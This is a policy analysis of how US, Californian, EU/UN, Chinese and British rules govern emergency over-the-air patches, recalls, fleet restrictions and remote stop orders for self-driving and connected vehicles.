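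Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told the workshop that over-the-air fixes usually reach more vehicles because owners don't have to visit a dealer. He said the agency would oversee them like other recalls but was looking at more flexible ways to notify owners. Participants also discussed how over-the-air recalls should work for self-driving cars. NHTSA took public comments until 5 December and has not yet decided what to change.

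In January 2025, NHTSA had already proposed requiring electronic recall notices (NHTSA, 2025). Makers could send them by several methods, including email, text messages and alerts on the car's own screen, according to Sedgwick (2025). The electronic notice could be shorter than the recall letter but could not contradict it (Crowell, *NHTSA Publishes Updated Proposed Rule on Manufacturer Recall Notifications*).

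An alert on the car's screen would reach the person driving, who may not be the registered owner. An attacker who had compromised the update channel might also be able to block the alert or display a false one. The maker would then need another way to contact owners, such as a letter. State motor vehicle departments can also send notices, which Morrison said sometimes led to two or three times as many repairs as the maker's notices alone. NHTSA is offering states $1.5 million to improve the state notices, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*.

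### California's power to restrict a fleet

California requires a permit for self-driving cars, which gives its DMV a power that NHTSA lacks. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars run by Cruise blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV did not want to end the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to cut its fleet by half.

The rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 similarly let the California DMV reduce the number of cars in an area, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver or support worker in each car, according to its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. The November ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways was a restriction on one type of road.

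The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice of a restriction, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. If the cars belong to private owners, the company has to tell them about the restriction and the reason for it.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't specify a number of miles, a failure rate or a test. Comparing failures per encounter before and after the patch would make a stronger case than a few weeks without incidents.

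The company doesn't need the DMV's approval for the patch. The rules list seven changes that require an amended permit, such as adding a new type of road, raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, or allowing driving in a condition the permit had excluded, and software patches aren't among them. The company could immediately release a patch that helps cars avoid floodwater, but if the permit excluded heavy rain, it would need approval before using the patched cars in heavy rain. Such amendments can require more test miles and a revised safety case, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so makers have to allow for the delay.

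The DMV can also immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall for their driving system. This protects the public when a maker has no remedy, but it gives the maker a reason to finish the patch before reporting the defect. The five-day deadline for the federal report limits this delay, since NHTSA can fine a maker for reporting late. But the deadline runs from when the maker decides that a safety defect exists, and a maker that fears a suspension may take longer to decide. The DMV could reduce this incentive by making clear that it won't suspend cars the maker has already restricted adequately.

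The rules may change. Covington reports that the California Teamsters have promised to sue and that some leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Federal law may also override some of the design requirements, such as the one for an indicator showing that the driving system is on.

### Approval before release in Europe

The European Union and many countries outside it use type approval, in which a government authority checks a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. They apply United Nations vehicle regulations, including one on software updates and one on cybersecurity. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to comply with both.

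UN Regulation 156 requires a maker to have a system for managing updates and to pass an audit of it, which earns a certificate that lasts three years. For each update, the maker assesses whether it affects any function covered by the vehicle's approval. If it doesn't, the maker can release the update and keep a record. If it does, the maker has to ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Software that affects approved functions can carry an identification number, which an inspector can use to check whether the car has the approved version.

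A correction to the map display would probably need no new approval. Retraining a network that steers the car could well need one, even if the engineers meant to change only how it responds to school buses. The regulation has no general emergency exception for such a patch, so the maker can't release it first and apply for approval afterwards, although the authority can work quickly.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, also requires an audited management system, but it puts more pressure on the maker to act. The maker must monitor attacks, respond to dangerous weaknesses within a reasonable time, and report at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the maker's certificate if the response is inadequate. Withdrawal could block new approvals, but it wouldn't switch off cars already on the road.

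Together, the two regulations can require a maker to fix a weakness quickly and to wait for approval of the fix. The maker can reduce this conflict by keeping the security software and the driving model in separate files. It could then patch the security software at once and wait for approval only of the new driving model. It could also ask the authority to approve, as part of the original design, a restricted mode with the risky function switched off. In an emergency, the maker could then switch cars to that mode without making an unapproved change.

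More specific rules cover automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else but remains ready to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and requires the maker to have its safety management audited and to report incidents after approval. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. A patch that changes the approved driving function still needs to be reassessed.

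If vehicles pose a serious risk, EU law requires the maker to take corrective measures immediately and inform the authorities. National authorities can restrict the vehicles or order a recall, and the European Commission can also intervene. A maker can end its own robotaxi service or tell owners to stop using a function without waiting for approval, so these are the most dependable first steps in Europe.

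### China and Britain

China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened their control of over-the-air updates in a joint notice in February 2025. A carmaker must file an update with the ministry before sending it. If the update changes technical details that the ministry approved, the carmaker must get the approval amended. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's consent. When an update fixes a safety defect, the carmaker must also file a recall with the market regulator, so it can't present the fix as a routine improvement.

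Even a simple emergency patch begins with a filing, and a patch to a robotaxi's driving model may need consent first. The market regulator can order a recall, and the ministry can act against a model's approval. Local authorities also control where robotaxis operate.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can be used on the roads as a self-driving car. Each authorised car has a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act does not require approval of every patch, but regulations under it or the conditions of an authorisation could. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent cases.

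| | Can an emergency patch go out first? | Who can stop or restrict the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Yes | The maker; NHTSA can order a recall, but not quickly |
| California | Yes, unless the company also needs a wider permit | The DMV, immediately if there is an imminent hazard |
| UN and EU rules | Only if it leaves approved functions unchanged | National authorities; the European Commission can also act |
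| China | Not before filing; some patches also need consent | National regulators and local authorities |
| Britain | Depends on regulations and conditions still to come | The transport secretary |

### The dispute over prior approval

Prior approval gives someone outside the company a chance to stop a bad patch, but the compromised version stays on the cars during the review. The earlier staged-rollout example can be extended to compare these two risks. In that example, the compromise harms two people a day, the patch has a 10% chance of being bad and harming 200 people, and a three-day trial exposes 95% of bad patches.

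Suppose a regulator then takes ten days to review the patch, and the compromise harms 20 more people in that time. Since the trial has already caught most bad patches, even a perfect review would prevent only $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 200 = 1$ harm on average. The review would be worthwhile only if it took less than half a day, or if a restriction had already made the compromise less than a twentieth as harmful.

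If the maker had skipped its trial, a perfect review would prevent about 20 harms, as many as the delay would cause. Prior approval is therefore most valuable when the regulator can't trust the maker's tests and the cars are safely restricted while they wait, rather than still driving with a dangerous fault.

A review is also unlikely to catch every fault. Volvo itself took weeks to reproduce its 2025 brake fault, and an official reading test reports would probably have missed it too. A regulator might be better at noticing that a maker had tested too few situations or had changed its simulator between releases.

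Makers mostly object to delay and to procedures they see as outdated. Elon Musk has called "recall" an "outdated and inaccurate" word for an over-the-air fix, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. Teslarati reports that a petition by Sawyer Merritt, who posts about Tesla on X, asked NHTSA to stop classifying such updates as recalls and to end paper notices. The complaint about paper is reasonable when the car already has the fix. Ending the classification would be much riskier because it carries the legal duties to report the defect, offer a free remedy and track completion. Without completion reports, the public would not know how many cars in Tesla's Autosteer recall still lack the update.

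Makers also worry about having to reveal too much. During California's rulemaking, commenters objected that the required safety case was too broad and that outside reviewers might see confidential information. The DMV kept the requirement and said contracts would protect confidentiality. It can now bring in outside experts to examine a safety case, so its review depends less on the maker's own account.

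Independent critics argue that NHTSA's reliance on makers weakens the remedies. techyes' *Tesla autopilot recall nhtsa software safety problems* quotes a Carnegie Mellon researcher who thought Tesla's Autosteer remedy looked like a compromise to avoid another year of negotiation. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, agreed, saying that NHTSA strongly prefers voluntary recalls and that Tesla probably used this preference as leverage. Both were inferring what happened in private talks, but NHTSA later decided to investigate the remedy, which is consistent with their concern that it was too weak.

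The information makers publish can also be unreliable. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, based on a Reuters investigation, arguing that Tesla had promoted its Full Self-Driving package with misleading safety statistics. The office also criticised gaps in NHTSA's own data. If the regulator can't calculate a failure rate for itself, it also has to rely on the maker's figures to check a patch after release.

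NHTSA prefers published performance standards to approving individual designs. NHTSA's *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026) argues that standards should set safety targets without dictating which technology to use. In July 2026, Morrison said the agency planned to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them. He wanted makers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complied, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

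Such tests could make emergency patches safer without adding a long review. A maker could run a standard school-bus test overnight, send NHTSA the results and release the patch the next day. But if the test is published, engineers might train a model to pass it without making the car much better at handling other buses, so NHTSA would need to keep some scenarios secret.

California reviews the return to service instead of the patch, which avoids part of the dilemma. The cars can receive the new software at once, but they stay off freeways until the DMV has seen the evidence. This works well for robotaxis and for faults limited to a known place or condition. It helps less with a steering fault that could appear on any road, because the only adequate restriction would be to stop using the driving system altogether.

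### Who holds the off switch

A government that can suspend a permit usually still relies on the company to stop the cars. California has added a more direct route for emergencies, which lets police, firefighters and other emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. An attacker who could forge these messages could clear robotaxis from a district, so the company has to verify the sender as carefully as it would for its own stop orders.

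The maker's access to the cars can be a security concern. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch VDL bus inside a mountain to block outside signals. It found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, and in theory could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. The buses were not self-driving, and Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access or could steer the bus remotely.

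Ruter could cut the connection by removing the bus's SIM card, but this would also block useful fixes. It also considered delaying incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the buses. A similar delay would let a robotaxi operator refuse a bad update, but it would slow down an emergency patch from an honest maker. The operator could delay new software and let authenticated stop orders through at once.

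The US Commerce Department's 2025 connected vehicle rule bars the sale of new passenger vehicles with certain communications or automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Similar limits on communications hardware start with model year 2030. The rule exempts some older software, but only if the linked companies stop maintaining or changing it after March 2026. A carmaker that uses the exemption therefore has to find someone else to write patches. This removes one possible route for a hostile update, but the carmaker may lose access to the engineers who know the software best.

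Private owners have some control too. Federal law doesn't force them to accept a recall repair, even if the car can install it overnight. But in California, the maker of a privately owned self-driving car must not let the driving system operate on public roads until the car has every available update that the maker has validated and released. An owner can refuse a patch but then has to drive by hand. The requirement doesn't cover driver assistance such as Autosteer.

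This rule deals with owners who are reluctant to install updates, but it could also push them into installing a bad one. After Jeep's failed release of October 2025, owners who waited were better off than those who accepted it at once. A maker that finds a fault in a release should therefore withdraw the release's validation immediately, so that cars without the dangerous update don't lose their driving system. If the older version is dangerous too, the system should stay off.

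When a maker goes out of business, there may be nobody left to send a patch or a stop order. Under US law, filing for bankruptcy to reorganise doesn't end a company's recall duties, but a company that is closing down may have no engineers or money to carry them out. After the electric carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, a leasing company that was buying about 3,000 of its cars learned that Fisker might not be able to move the cars' data to a new server. People could still drive those cars without the server, but a robotaxi might not be able to move at all.

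In California, makers must tell buyers that they can use a car's self-driving function only while the maker holds a valid permit. If the maker goes out of business and gives up its permit, owners may no longer use the function, even if the model has no known fault. This is safer than leaving an unsupported model in use for years, but it doesn't ensure that the cars will switch the function off. The expiring permission described earlier would switch it off automatically.

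A regulator could also require makers to leave the means of maintaining their cars with an independent custodian. To repair a driving model, a successor to the maker would need the source code, the training data, the simulator, the test results and the signing keys, along with engineers who understood them. It would be much simpler for the custodian to keep a signed order that disables the driving system once a car is parked. The custodian should need a second approval, from a court or regulator, before using that order.
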